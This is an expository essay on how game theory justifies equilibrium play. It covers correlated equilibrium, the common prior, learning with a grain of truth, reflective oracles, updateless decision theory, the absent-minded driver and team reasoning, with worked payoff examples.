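The equilibrium is Centre and Middle, which gives each player 3. But Row would play Top if she expected Right. Column would play Right if he expected Bottom, Row would play Bottom if she expected Left, and Column would play Left if he expected Top. A player can justify any of these four strategies by reasoning around this circle.

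Bernheim remarks that players who keep to the four corners, and are equally good at outguessing each other, average 3.5 each, which is more than they get in equilibrium. This arrangement is less stable than it sounds, because if Row thought Left and Right equally likely, Centre would give her 5 and either corner strategy only 3.5. Both players stay in the corners only if each thinks they can outguess the other.

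Bernheim treats the claim that people will play a Nash equilibrium as a psychological hypothesis about what they expect of each other. The hypothesis is sometimes a good one. If the players can talk beforehand but can't enforce what they agree, they have reason to agree on an equilibrium, because someone would have an incentive to break any other agreement. In other cases they have to rely on what seems obvious. Bernheim borrows Thomas Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives may both go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists may both go to the Empire State Building. But if a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows where the other would normally go, neither place is obvious.

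### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, agreed that a player should assign probabilities to the others' choices and maximise expected utility. He also agreed that the usual case for Nash equilibrium looks circular, since each player has a reason to play their part only if they expect the other to play theirs. But he thought that a more general kind of equilibrium, correlated equilibrium, follows from individual rationality given one further assumption.

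A game of Chicken with a referee illustrates this kind of equilibrium. The referee picks one of three profiles, each with probability 1/3: both drivers swerve, only Row dares, or only Column dares. She then tells each driver only his own action. Should he follow her instruction?

A driver told to dare knows that the referee has told the other to swerve. Daring gives him 7 and swerving gives him 6, so he dares. A driver told to swerve doesn't know what the other was told. Of the three profiles, two have him swerving. The other driver swerves in one of these and dares in the other, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. His expected payoff is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from swerving and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from daring, so he swerves. Each driver therefore does best to follow his instruction, as long as the other driver follows his.

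A driver who follows the referee's recommendations gets 6, 2 or 7 with equal probability, which averages 5. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then yields an average of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, about 4.67, and daring yields the same, 2/3 × 7. The drivers do worse without the referee because they choose independently and so crash one time in nine. Using a lottery to choose among the Nash equilibria couldn't give them 5 each either, because their payoffs add up to only 9 in either pure equilibrium and 28/3 in the mixed one.

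A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over strategy profiles such that each player, told only their own part, does best to follow it. If p(s) is the probability of the profile s, the condition is that for every player i, every strategy a that i might be told to play, and every alternative r,

Σ p(s) × [u_i(s) − u_i(s with r in place of a)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the profiles in which i plays a. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, and so does any lottery over Nash equilibria. Because the inequalities are linear in the probabilities, correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria. In Chicken, for example, the referee can do slightly better by telling both drivers to swerve half the time and using each of the other two profiles a quarter of the time. Each driver then averages 5.25. If she told both to swerve any more often than that, a driver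 told to swerve would dare. She can't help at all in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperation is strictly dominated.

Aumann's theorem is about players who have no referee. He imagines a list of possible states of the world, each of which specifies everything any player might be uncertain about, including what each player does and knows. A player knows only that the true state belongs to a certain group of states. She knows her own choice, so it is the same throughout the group. All the players start from the same probabilities over the states, and each conditions on her own information. If, in every state, each player maximises expected utility given her information, the profiles they play have the distribution of a correlated equilibrium.

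The proof is short. Given what she knows, a player can't gain by replacing the action she chooses with another. Suppose she adopts a rule, such as "whenever I would swerve, I'll dare". Within each group of states, the rule replaces one action with one other, so it doesn't help her there. If we average over the groups, weighting each by its prior probability, the rule doesn't help her overall either. This is the condition for a correlated equilibrium, with each player's own information taking the place of the referee's recommendation.

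The states include the player's own choice, the feature of such models that Levi rejected. Aumann answers that the model describes the players as an outside observer sees them, and the observer doesn't know what any of them will do. A player needs this outside view too, and taking it doesn't make her any less free to choose. She knows what she has learned, but the others don't, so to predict them she has to consider what they think she might have learned.

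### The common prior

The common prior is the assumption that the players start from the same probabilities, and in the Stag Hunt we can calculate how much it adds to common knowledge of rationality. Let b be the probability that only Row hunts stag in a correlated equilibrium. When Row hunts stag, Column must do so at least three times out of four, or Row would switch to hare, so the probability that both hunt stag is at least 3b. When Column hunts hare, Row can hunt stag at most three times out of four, or Column would switch to stag, so the probability that both hunt hare is at least b/3. The same bounds hold if we exchange the players, so they fail to coordinate at most 3/8 of the time. With common knowledge of rationality alone, they could fail every time, since one hunter may always expect stag while the other always expects hare.

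Without the common prior, the proof still works for each player separately, but each uses her own probabilities, so there may be no single distribution that satisfies everyone's inequalities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, the common prior makes the equilibrium objective. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that Aumann's claim to have derived equilibrium from Bayesian rationality depends on this assumption, which he calls controversial.

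People with a common prior can disagree, but only if they have different information. Two doctors, for example, can reach different views of a patient because they have treated different patients before. In the abstract of *Correlated Equilibrium as an expression of Bayesian Rationality*, information can include experience, upbringing and genetic makeup.

Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that the prior describes the players at a stage that never occurred, before they had any experience or upbringing. If the prior is only a device for representing what the players believe now, it is hard to see why rationality should require them all to have the same one. In Savage's theory, on which Aumann relied, probabilities describe one person's preferences, and the axioms don't require two people to have the same prior.

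Aumann replied that the common prior assumption needs no earlier stage, because one can express it in terms of the players' present beliefs. Roughly, if their beliefs fit a common prior, it can't be common knowledge that each side expects to gain from a bet between them. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent and Bob thinks it is 40 per cent. Bob could sell Ann a ticket for 55 cents that pays a dollar if it rains, and each would expect to gain 15 cents, so their beliefs don't fit a common prior.

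The reply gives the common prior assumption a clear meaning, but Gul also denied that rationality requires it, and he seems to be right. Ann and Bob may disagree even though each has consistent beliefs and responds sensibly to evidence, so their willingness to bet does not show that either has made a mistake. A common prior is more plausible for players with similar histories, but it is then a fact about those players rather than a requirement of rationality.

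### Conditions for Nash equilibrium

Even with a common prior, the players may reach a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium, as the drivers with the referee do. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, worked out what else the players would have to know for a Nash equilibrium. They call the probabilities a player assigns to the others' moves her conjecture. With two players, the conditions of Spohn's theorem are enough. If each knows the payoffs, the other's rationality and the other's conjecture, their conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need a common prior, and none of these facts has to be common knowledge, since neither player needs to know that the other knows them.

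In the Stag Hunt, for example, suppose Row thinks Column will hunt stag with probability 0.8. Stag is then her only best reply. Column knows her conjecture and knows that she is rational, so he is certain she will hunt stag, and stag is his only best reply too. But Row knows his conjecture and his rationality, so she should be certain that he will hunt stag, which contradicts her conjecture of 0.8. The only conjectures consistent with this reasoning are the game's three Nash equilibria: certainty of stag on both sides, certainty of hare on both sides, and a probability of 3/4 for stag on both sides, which makes each hunter indifferent.

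The theorem is about the players' beliefs, so their actions can still lead to a bad outcome. In Chicken, each driver may think the other will swerve with probability 2/3 and know that the other thinks the same. Both are then indifferent between swerving and driving straight, so both may drive straight and crash even though their conjectures form an equilibrium.

With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need the stronger assumptions that the players have a common prior and that their conjectures are common knowledge. One reason is that two players may have different conjectures about a third. If Ann expects Carol to go left and Bob expects her to go right, each can choose a best reply, but no strategy for Carol matches both expectations. The stronger assumptions rule out such disagreement, because people with a common prior can't disagree when their opinions are common knowledge.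 Aumann and Brandenburger give examples to show that their conditions can't be relaxed.

Game theorists often include the payoffs and the players' rationality in the description of a game. How players come to know each other's conjectures is harder to explain. An agreement of the kind Bernheim describes could give them this knowledge, since players who have agreed to hunt stag, and trust each other to do so, know each other's expectations. Players who can't talk would have to learn them from experience.

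### Learning to predict each other

Bernheim doubted that playing a game repeatedly would bring people to equilibrium. He argued that players who know they will meet again are playing a new, larger game, and that they must still choose their strategies for it without knowing each other's. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer analyzed this larger game in 1993. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes Kalai and Lehrer's result and the work that followed.

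In Kalai and Lehrer's model, the players repeat a game forever and see every move. A strategy specifies what a player does after any possible history. Each player starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be using. She chooses a strategy that maximises her expected utility, giving later rounds less weight, and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Unlike Spohn's Charlie and Lucy, who treated each other as irregular dice, she can consider opponents who respond to what she does. She knows her own payoffs, but she needn't know the other players' payoffs or assume that those players are rational.

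The theorem requires each player's prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. When this holds, the players learn to predict each other, and their play gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Even a tiny grain is enough, because of how Bayes' rule works. Suppose Row gives probability 1/1000 to Column's actual strategy, and that this strategy never randomises. However long they play, the probability she gave in advance to the moves he has made is at least 1/1000, because his strategy was certain to produce them. That probability is also the product of the probabilities she gave to his moves one at a time. If she had given ten of his moves a probability of 1/2 or less, the product would be at most 1/1024, which is below 1/1000. So she can give his move a probability of 1/2 or less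 at most nine times in the whole infinite game. Once she predicts well, the best reply to her predictions is almost a best reply to what he does. When this holds for every player, their strategies are approximately in equilibrium.

Wyeth and colleagues repeat Kalai and Lehrer's example of a prior with a grain of truth in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate up to some round and defect from then on, plus one that never defects first. All of these strategies defect forever once anyone has defected. If Row is nearly sure that Column will first defect in round ten, she does better to defect in round nine, because she gets 5 in that round instead of 3. If she is nearly sure that he will never defect first, and each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to her. Defecting now gets her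 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 9 = 14, so she cooperates. Whatever her prior over these strategies, her best reply is one of them, so if Column's prior gives each of them some probability, it gives some to the strategy she plays.

Which equilibrium the players reach depends on their priors. If both are confident enough that the other will never defect first, they cooperate forever. If both expect an early defection, they soon defect forever.

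### The grain of truth problem

The players in that example consider only one narrow family of strategies. A broad family with the same property is much harder to find. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why by tracing an attempt to repair a family that fails. Suppose each player has a list of strategies the other might be using, and Row's best reply to her beliefs is not on Column's list. If we add it and have Column give it some probability, his beliefs change. His best reply may then change too, and the new one may not be on Row's list. If we add it there, her beliefs change, and her new best reply may again be missing from his list. To avoid repeating this process, we need lists that already contain the players' best replies to beliefs about the strategies on those lists.

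In Matching Pennies, two rational players who don't randomise can't both have the other's strategy on their list. Each round, the players show heads or tails, and Row wins if the coins match while Column wins if they differ. If each had the other's strategy on their list, both would learn to predict the other's moves. Each would then win nearly every round, which is impossible because only one player can win a round.

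John Nachbar turned this kind of difficulty into an impossibility theorem in 1997. It covers repeated games like Matching Pennies, where neither player has a move that is always at least as good as the alternatives, and where a player does better by moving second than by moving first. As Wyeth and colleagues present it, a class of strategies for such a game can't meet all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other's moves.
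- The class remains the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of heads and tails.
- For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class has one that doesn't randomise and that only ever makes moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- The class always contains a strategy that is close to a best reply.

Each condition seems reasonable. If I think you might play heads every time, I should also allow that you might play tails every time. And if I think you might be tossing a coin to choose each move, it would be odd to rule out every definite sequence of heads and tails.

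Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that randomising doesn't easily solve this problem. They added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each player's payoffs. A player who maximises expected utility has a reason to randomise in Matching Pennies only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If winning with heads is worth 1.003 to her instead of 1, this holds for only one probability of her opponent playing heads, and the chance that she assigns exactly that probability is zero. Both players therefore make a definite choice in every round, and two players who don't randomise can't both learn to predict each other and act on what they have learned.

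### Reflective oracles

Players that are computer programs face the same circle in another form. Suppose two programs play Matching Pennies and each has the other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives such programs a different way to predict each other. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute. The paper's oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", even when M consults the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

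The random answers prevent a contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong, because the program would never return 1 after a yes and would always return 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is an oracle that answers all such questions consistently. Like Nash's proof that equilibria exist, theirs uses a fixed-point theorem.

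An agent with two options can use the oracle to maximise expected utility. With utilities measured on a scale from 0 to 1, it writes a program that returns 1 with probability

(EU(first option) − EU(second option) + 1)/2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when the first option is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then takes the first option if the answer is yes and the second if the answer is no. It doesn't need a special rule for other players, who are programs in its environment.

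The Stag Hunt shows how this works with two such agents. Let p be the probability that Column's program hunts stag. With the payoffs divided by 4 to fit the scale, stag is worth p to Row and hare is worth 3/4. Her program therefore returns 1 with probability (p + 1/4)/2, which is above 1/2 when p is above 3/4. Column's program is built the same way, so p also depends on the oracle's answers. The oracle can be consistent in three ways. It can always answer yes to both agents, so both hunt stag and each answer is correct. It can always answer no, so both hunt hare. It can also answer yes to each agent with probability 3/4, which makes each program return 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and so permits the random answers.

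These are again the three Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, in general, the oracle's answers to such agents are consistent exactly when the agents play a Nash equilibrium. So agents who only maximise causal expected utility will play one. In a mixed equilibrium the oracle supplies the randomness, so no agent has to randomise between options that it regards as equally good.

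The converse of the theorem also holds, so every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. This is the main weakness of reflective oracles as a foundation for game theory. Both hunters would be better off with the oracle that leads them to hunt the stag, but the oracle that leads them to hunt hares is just as consistent. Neither expected utility nor the definition of a reflective oracle determines which one they use, so something else must. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every reflective oracle leads these agents to defect. An oracle that led players to outcomes they all prefer would have to meet some requirement beyond consistency, and whoever set that requirement would have decided how the games should be played before the agents started to reason.

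### Agents that start with a grain of truth

Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem for a very broad class of strategies, completing work that Leike, Taylor and others began in 2016. The class contains every strategy that a program could carry out with the help of a given reflective oracle, including all ordinary computable strategies. Its members can also compute best replies to beliefs about the class, because they can query the oracle about what other members will do instead of running them. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a single strategy within the class that works like a prior over the whole class, giving every member's behaviour at least some fixed share of the probability. Players who use this strategy as their belief about each other have a grain of truth, so by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In Matching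 Pennies, players who care very little about later rounds end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

This doesn't contradict Nachbar, because the class fails his condition about non-randomising strategies. One strategy in the class queries the oracle in each round t for what program t would do, then does the opposite. Every non-randomising strategy in the class is program t for some t, so in round t it makes a move that this contrary strategy would never make. Foster and Young's argument fails because the class excludes payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle's answers can be set to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

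Wyeth and colleagues also deal with players who don't know what game they are in. Such a player can be too cautious to find out, because a Bayesian who thinks an option might be disastrous may never try it. To make players explore, they use Thompson sampling, in which each player occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best reply then approaches 1. An ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracles by making a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although no one can tell when they have settled.

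However, all the players must use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify. They suggest that it might make sense for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. The shared oracle has much the same role as the common prior in Aumann's theorem. Both give the players a common starting point that their own rationality doesn't supply, and the players reach equilibrium in large part because of it.

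Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative to reflective oracles that also leads to a different equilibrium. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else they observe, so each agent has beliefs about a whole universe that includes itself. With their prediction method, an agent can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same method, which provides the grain of truth. The prior gives higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions. Two similar agents can be described together more briefly than two different ones, so each agent initially expects some similarity between itself and the others.

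Such an agent reasons as an evidential decision theorist does, so it cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it thinks the other agent is similar enough to itself. The cases Meulemans and colleagues have in mind include AI agents that are copies of the same model. They prove that their agents converge to approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, since two copies may cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

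The equilibrium is called subjective because the agents' beliefs may be wrong about choices that no one makes. An agent that always cooperates never sees how the other would respond if the agent itself defected, just as the firm that went on producing 4 never saw how its follower would respond to 6. The agent may cooperate forever because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the other would defect along with it. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, in which the agents' beliefs about their similarity are correct, but they need further conditions to prove that agents will approach it.

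## Which games can be solved as if there were one decision-maker?

If all the players in a game have the same utility function, they can treat the game as one person's decision, as Vladimir Slepnev pointed out in 2018. Each player finds the strategy profile with the highest expected utility and plays her part in it. No other profile is worth more, so no player can do better by departing from this one alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

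The Prisoner's Dilemma falls outside this boundary. The players' total payoff is highest when both cooperate, but each player values only her own payoff, and defecting against a cooperator raises it from 3 to 5. If each player's payoff were instead the total, mutual cooperation would be worth 6 to each, lone defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Neither would have a reason to defect, but they would be playing a different game. Slepnev thinks the dilemma should fall outside. Players who share a utility function have nothing to gain by cheating. In the dilemma they do, so a player would need detailed proofs about how the other reasons to cooperate safely.

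Slepnev was simplifying updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). UDT recommends the policy that was best given the agent's beliefs before it observed anything. In one of Dai's examples, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so UDT recommends paying.

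Dai's agent considers what would follow if its own algorithm gave a certain output, which lets it account for its copies and anyone predicting it. Slepnev had told people for years that they couldn't use UDT in real life, because they would have to prove theorems about other people's minds. He now thought they could use it with anyone who shared their utility function and was rational enough.

### The absent-minded driver

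In a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, the players who share a utility function are one man at two different times. He is driving home past two exits that look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Before setting out, he chooses a probability p of continuing whenever he comes to an exit. His expected utility is

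4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. If he can't randomise, the best he can do is always drive on, for a payoff of 1.

The puzzle arises when he reaches an exit. On this plan, he comes to the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so he might give a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein considered what happens if he now chooses p again. The rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p² from the first exit and 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p from the second. The weighted average, 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p), is greatest at p = 1/3. He seems to have a reason to abandon his plan, although he knew all along that he would reach an exit. If he continued with probability 1/3 at every exit, his average payoff would be only 1.

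Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), denied any inconsistency. They argued that the driver controls only what he does at his current exit, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is at the first exit, leaving gives him 0 and driving on gives him 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he is at the second, leaving gives him 4 and driving on gives him 1. He is at the first exit with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5, so leaving is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6 and driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to change his plan.

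Bad plans can also pass this test. Suppose the driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. The best plan is always to drive on. But if his plan is always to leave, he knows that any exit he reaches is the first. Leaving there gives him 1, while driving on would give him 0 because he would leave at the second exit. So he keeps to his plan and gets 1 instead of 2.

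Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) shows that this pattern is general for agents that, like the driver, can respond only to what they currently observe. CDT is causal decision theory. SIA is a rule that makes the probability of being in a situation proportional to how often the agent gets there, and the driver used it to arrive at 3/5. The paper proves that the best policy always passes the test, though other policies may pass as well.

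Slepnev's short argument doesn't prove this, because the driver can't change his policy at one exit only. Taylor proves it by considering a small change everywhere. If some other action were better, the agent could take it slightly more often whenever it made the same observation. The small gains would add up, so the original policy could not have been the best.

This proof depends on randomising. If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is always to drive on, and he is equally likely to be at either exit. Leaving is then worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2 and driving on is worth 1, so the plan fails the test. Always leaving also fails, because driving on at the first exit would let him leave at the second for 4. Dai (2009), in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asked why Aumann and his colleagues hadn't simply told the driver to work out the best plan again at each exit and follow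 it. UDT recommends this approach, which works whether or not the driver can randomise. Dai suggested that one reason for resisting the approach is that the driver never uses the probability that he is at the first exit, though it seems he should.

Similar reasoning can lead a causal decision theorist to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from the idea that the predictor may be simulating you to decide whether to put in the million. If you might be the simulation, taking one box might cause the million to be there. Suppose you think there is a 1/2 probability that you are the simulation, and you care about what the real person receives. Then taking one box gains an average of $500,000 and gives up an average of $500. Cooper and colleagues study how far this approach extends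 to other problems.

### Choosing an action or a whole policy

The driver makes the same observation at every exit. When observations can differ, it matters whether the agent chooses a single action or a whole policy. In Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent uses its prior to choose the best action in response to the observation it has just made. In 2010, Dai found a case in which this fails.

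Someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each its number. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Copy 1 considers what its choice implies about copy 2. If it thinks copy 2 will choose the same option as it does, it expects nothing from either option. If it thinks copy 2 will choose the opposite of whatever it chooses, it expects $10 from either, so it may as well take A. Copy 2 can reason the same way and also take A, in which case both get nothing.

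In Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, each copy compares policies without considering its own number. A policy assigns a choice to each number, and two of the four possible policies give the copies different choices. Since the copies run the same program, they pick the same one of these two, perhaps "A if I am 1, B if I am 2", and each then makes the choice assigned to its own number.

Slepnev used two games to explain what the change from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1 achieves. In both, Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, and each has two buttons. In the matching game, they each win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. In the obedience game, an experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and may tell them different things. They each win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither obeys.

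Slepnev considers agents that act on what they can prove. In the matching game, Alice and Bob are in the same position, so an agent using UDT 1.0 can prove that it will win $200 if everyone in that position presses button 2. In the obedience game, Alice may be told to press button 1 and Bob button 2. With UDT 1.0, Alice can't prove what she will win if everyone told to press button 1 does so, because Bob received a different instruction. With UDT 1.1, she can consider the policy "press whichever button I'm told to" and prove that it yields $500. The obedience game therefore needs UDT 1.1 even though it has only one equilibrium, while UDT 1.0 solves the matching game, which has more than one. Slepnev concluded that choosing whole policies lets agents reach more equilibria and has nothing to do with equilibrium selection.

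Abram Demski, another writer on decision theory, disagreed about both games. In the obedience game, he couldn't see why Alice would need UDT 1.1, since obeying is better unless she thinks that her obeying makes Bob less likely to obey. In the matching game, he thought UDT 1.0 would press button 2 only if it happened to believe that the players' choices were correlated in the right way. Choosing the best joint policy doesn't depend on this belief, and that policy is one of the game's equilibria, so Demski saw choosing it as a way of selecting an equilibrium. Slepnev replied that Demski was imagining agents that weigh likelihoods instead of looking for proofs.

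Demski seems to be right about the obedience game. If Bob obeys, Alice gets $500 by obeying and $100 by disobeying. If Bob disobeys, she gets $100 by obeying and nothing by disobeying. Obeying is better whatever Bob does, so an ordinary expected utility maximiser would obey without any theory of policies. The game is hard only for an agent that needs to prove exactly how much it will win. Dai's example with two copies is a better argument for UDT 1.1, because whether A or B is better depends on what the other copy does.

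### What a shared aim leaves open

Slepnev first claimed that a player could follow the best joint policy without assuming that the others would. A reader objected that if the others have all settled on something worse, a player may do best to join them. In the matching game, if Alice knows Bob will press button 1, she gets $100 by pressing it too and nothing by pressing button 2. She should press button 2 only if she thinks Bob will press it with probability above 1/3. Slepnev accepted that a shared utility function at most justifies Alice in assuming that Bob will follow the best joint policy, and added that he kept changing his mind about the idea.

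Ties are another difficulty. If both buttons in the matching game paid $200, there would be two best joint policies, and Alice and Bob might follow different ones. If they chose by tossing separate coins, they would win nothing half the time. Slepnev regards tie-breaking as a technical detail that every decision theory has to deal with. That is true for one person, who can break a tie any way she likes, but Alice and Bob have to break it the same way. Dai's copies do so because they run the same program, while two strangers would need a rule they already share.

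The players also need to agree about which policy is best. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, argued that UDT 1.1 works within a single agent because it is reasonable to assume that all its instances start from the same prior. Different agents may start from different priors. If Alice and Bob have the same utility function but Bob thinks someone has probably swapped the prizes, Alice will press button 2 and Bob will press button 1, because each follows the joint policy that is best by their own prior. Demski thinks that players usually come to agree by learning from experience, and that an agent that decides from its prior alone gives up this way of reaching agreement.

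The Stag Hunt is close to the boundary. Both hunters most prefer to hunt stag together, but they have different utility functions, because when Row hunts stag alone, Row gets 0 and Column gets 3. Slepnev suggested extending his boundary to players who can jointly secure the highest expected utility possible for each of them. The Stag Hunt meets this condition because hunting stag together gives each hunter 4, the highest payoff in the table. The extension doesn't cover the other games. The two drivers in Chicken can't both get 7, two players dividing ten dollars can't both get all ten, and the two prisoners can't both get 5. In those games, the players have different favourite outcomes and may have to bargain.

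Even with this extension, a hunter needs to be confident enough that her partner will hunt stag. Slepnev proposed his boundary to identify the part of game theory that decision theory can handle. He doubted that decision theory would ever handle the rest, and compared trying to reduce game theory to decision theory with going back from Einstein to Newton.

### Team reasoning

Economists studied games like the matching game, which they call Hi-Lo, long before Slepnev did. Almost anyone can see that both players should press button 2. But if Alice reasons as an individual, she faces the same regress of expectations as the stag hunters.

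The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people solve such games by team reasoning. Alice asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what Bob will probably do?" She finds the pair of choices that is best for the two of them and does her part. Pressing button 2 together is better for the team than pressing button 1 together, so Alice can choose button 2 without first working out what Bob expects her to do.

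Alice's calculation is the same as Slepnev's, but its justification is different. Slepnev wanted the joint policy to be an equilibrium, so that each player would have an individual reason to follow it. A team reasoner acts as a member of the group and doesn't need that reason. If two prisoners reason as a team and the team's aim is to maximize their total payoff, they cooperate, even though each could do better by defecting. Team reasoning therefore applies to more games than Slepnev's boundary allows, but only for players who have adopted the team's aim.

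Bacharach thought that whether someone reasons as a team member depends on how she sees the situation, and that a team has to allow for members who see it differently. Suppose each hunter in the Stag Hunt reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise hunts hare, and the team's aim is the total of the two payoffs. If team reasoners hunt stag, the total is 8 when both hunters are team reasoners, 3 when only one is, and 6 when neither is. The expected total is

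8w² + 3 × 2w(1 − w) + 6(1 − w)² = 6 − 6w + 8w².

If they hunt hare, the total is always 6, so the team should hunt stag only if w is above 3/4, the same confidence that an individual hunter needs. Sugden also thought that a person has reason to play her part only if she has some assurance that the others will play theirs. Team reasoning thus explains why players would aim at the better equilibrium, but each still needs evidence that the others are aiming at it too.

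### When the players' interests are opposed

In a two-person zero-sum game, a player can do well without such evidence. At the river with three bridges, the fugitive's equilibrium strategy gives him about a 60 per cent chance of surviving, whichever bridge the pursuer chooses. It is also his minimax strategy, which makes his worst expected result as good as possible. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-person zero-sum game, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee herself equals the lowest to which the other can limit her. The pursuer therefore has a strategy that limits the fugitive's chance of surviving to about 60 per cent, even if he knows that strategy.

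A player who relies on this guarantee can miss a better result against a weak opponent. Suppose the pursuer waits at the rocks nine times in ten and at the safe bridge otherwise. If the fugitive knew this, he could take the safe bridge and survive 90 per cent of the time, but with his minimax strategy he survives only 60 per cent of the time. This supports Spohn's view that a player with evidence about her opponent should use it. Minimax is more attractive when she has no such evidence, or when her opponent may be better than she is at spotting patterns.

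Minimax does badly when the players want the same thing. The most Alice can guarantee herself in the matching game is an average of about $67, by pressing button 1 with probability 2/3 and button 2 with probability 1/3. This strategy protects her against a Bob who is trying to make her lose, but the real Bob has no reason to do that because he would lose too.

### How hard are the calculations?

Taylor compared decision theory and zero-sum games with two classes that computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. One of them, NP, consists of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution that would make the answer yes. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. In Taylor's example, you have a list of items with weights and values, and you want to know whether you can pack a bag with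 items that together weigh less than one figure and are worth at least another. Thirty items allow more than a billion selections, but you can check any one of them by adding up its weights and values.

PSPACE consists of the questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, with no limit on time. Taylor's example is whether one player can force a win from a given position in the board game Reversi, on a board of any size. A computer can answer this by following one line of play to the end of the game, then backing up and trying another. This may take an enormous amount of time, but the computer only has to remember the line it is currently examining.

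The two questions have different logical forms:

- Packing a bag: is there an x such that the condition holds?
- Winning at Reversi: is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, for every reply to that, and so on, you win?

Taylor thought that people need two ways of thinking for these two kinds of problem. When nobody opposes you, you can plan far ahead and do whatever seems likely to work. Against an opponent, you can plan only up to the point where they could interfere, and you have to check each plan for weaknesses they could attack. Farming is like the bag problem, and defending a border is like Reversi. Taylor did not claim that these two kinds cover every problem. She left out games in which the players' interests are only partly opposed, and the Nash equilibria of those games are hard to compute in a different way.

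One reader objected that you usually can't check whether a plan has the highest possible expected utility without looking for better plans yourself. Taylor agreed, but replied that anyone who could answer questions in NP could narrow in on the best value by asking whether some plan is worth at least 50, then whether one is worth at least 75, and so on. This works only if it is easy to calculate how much a given plan is worth. Another reader pointed out that choosing an opening move in Reversi is a decision problem where that calculation isn't easy.

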